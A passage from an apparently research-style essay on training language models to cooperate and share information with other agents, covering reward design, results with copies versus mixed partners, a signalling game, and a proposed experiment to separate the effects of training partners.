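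$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P_i,$$

and rewards a message for lowering the total. If a true rating raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each term falls by one bit and the message is worth two bits. Repeating a rating that everyone already knows is worth nothing. The method also rewards useful requests and correct use of what an agent has heard.

The researchers then tested the models on seven kinds of joint task the models had not practised. The table gives the average gain over the starting model, in percentage points, and the results for the same self-play when only the team's final choice was rewarded.

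| Starting model | Rewarded for the final choice | Rewarded for useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.4 | 4.0 |

Scores on tests of general ability changed by less than one point, so the gains do not simply reflect better reasoning. The gains are modest, and some on single tasks are within the variation between runs. On a hidden-facts test much like Anthropic's, Qwen3-8B rose from 64% to 75%. Practice with copies did little on its own, and the larger gains came when training specifically rewarded useful messages.

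This makes deliberate training a realistic explanation for part of Mythos 5's lead, but it does not show that Anthropic used any. Anthropic also observes that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own interests, but is not disposed to act on this without a reminder. On that view, general training supplies most of the knowledge, and further training makes a model use it. This fits o3's behaviour in Yadav and colleagues' game better than either reading alone, since o3 knew how to share and did so once sharing was rewarded.

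### What tests with copies can show

Nearly all these tests paired a model with copies of itself, and copies behave alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of the code the same name. In another, several agents that could write about anything each titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at once.

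This similarity can make a model look better or worse at dealing with others than it is. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies that cannot talk to each other often coordinate well when they have to choose the same action, but open-weight models did poorly when they had to choose different ones. Three copies of Mythos 5 may likewise reach a truce easily because each proposes terms it would accept. Anthropic's 98% figure does not show how Mythos 5 would do against another company's agent.

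Results with mixed pairs suggest that models work together somewhat less well when they differ. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), which used a game where one model sends another a hidden signal, pairs of different models did consistently worse than pairs of copies. In Davidson and colleagues' mazes, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36 with a copy of itself and no better with the stronger GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, from its own family, it scored 0.61 or 0.71, depending on which model started. The loss is not always large. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) mixed Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini in teams playing Hanabi, and the mixed teams scored between teams made up entirely of one model or the other. Agents that learn such games by conventional reinforcement learning usually do much worse with unfamiliar partners, probably because they have no common language to rely on.

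A shared language still leaves some things open. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. Alice can switch a light on or off for free, or pay 5 points to show Bob the animal. The team gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one, so showing the animal guarantees 5. If Bob guesses from the light and reads it as Alice meant with probability $p$, the expected reward is

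$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

This is higher than 5 only if $p$ is above 0.75. Strangers have no reason to be that confident, since the light could equally stand for either animal. But Gemini 3 Pro used it to mean "cat", GPT-5.2 read it as "dog", and each treated its own choice as the natural one.

Knowing that the partner was a copy did not help either. GPT-5.2 showed Bob the animal in about 75% of games without that information, but in only about 5% when the prompt stated that an identical model was playing Bob. In the rest of those games, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. More capable models were not reliably better. Extra reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

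Both models consistently chose the safe option when given the same short written rule against arbitrary conventions. Such a rule could replace some training if developers agree on it. But in other games, the rule stopped agents from forming useful conventions as they played.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

A developer could start from one base model, train copies of it in different roles, and test them all with agents that none of them has met. A task with split information would suit this well, because the branches can work on the same problems and differ only in how they get what they need:

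- One branch receives all the information and works alone, with a program checking its answers.
- One works alone and receives its reward from a judge.
- One reads a critic's comments and revises its answer.
- One has to draw the missing information out of a simulated user.
- One competes with a copy of itself for the right answer.
- One works with copies of itself.
- One works with models from several developers, some of which are mistaken or dishonest.

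Every branch would get the same amount of computation. The test partners would come from other model families and would include honest, careless and lying agents, as well as some with conflicting instructions. Each branch would also solve problems alone, so that the developer can separate better cooperation from better reasoning. Let $P_k$ be branch $k$'s score with unfamiliar agents and $S_k$ its score alone. The contribution of its training role is then roughly

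$$D_k = (P_k - P_{\text{alone}}) - (S_k - S_{\text{alone}}),$$

where "alone" marks the branch that trained without a second model. Suppose that branch scores 50 with strangers and 72 by itself, while the branch with varied partners scores 60 and 70. The latter's contribution is $10 - (-2) = 12$ points.

If general ability is all that matters, $D_k$ should be close to zero for every branch. If models need practice with others, $D_k$ should be clearly positive for the branches that had partners and close to zero for the one that had only a judge. A gap between the branch trained with copies and the branch trained with varied partners would show how much of what a model learns from practice applies only to its own kind. *PopGen* (2026) gives some reason to expect such a gap, since it found that training with partners that have meaningfully different strategies improves cooperation with new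 partners.

A developer needs around 1,600 test episodes per branch to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two branches that succeed about half the time. Each branch also needs several training runs, because the same method can produce cooperation in one run and greed in the next. The developer also needs to measure the partners' behaviour separately, because a trained agent can change it. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), a single Qwen3 model fine-tuned to cooperate raised the cooperation rate in a group with Llama models without this training from 65% to 92%.

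Several studies have carried out parts of this design. Chen and colleagues varied the reward while keeping the base model and task fixed. Liu and colleagues followed models through successive stages of training. Yuan and colleagues trained one model on different games and tested it alone and in teams. In all three studies, the other agents were copies of the model. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) changed the partner from a frozen model in training to a copy in testing, and the trained model still scored 6.4 percentage points higher than its starting version.

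Researchers outside the AI labs could run the full experiment on small open models. The results might not hold for the strongest models, because a weak model may need practice to learn what a strong one can infer without it. Only a lab could test that, by training several versions of a frontier model that differ only in the partners they trained with.
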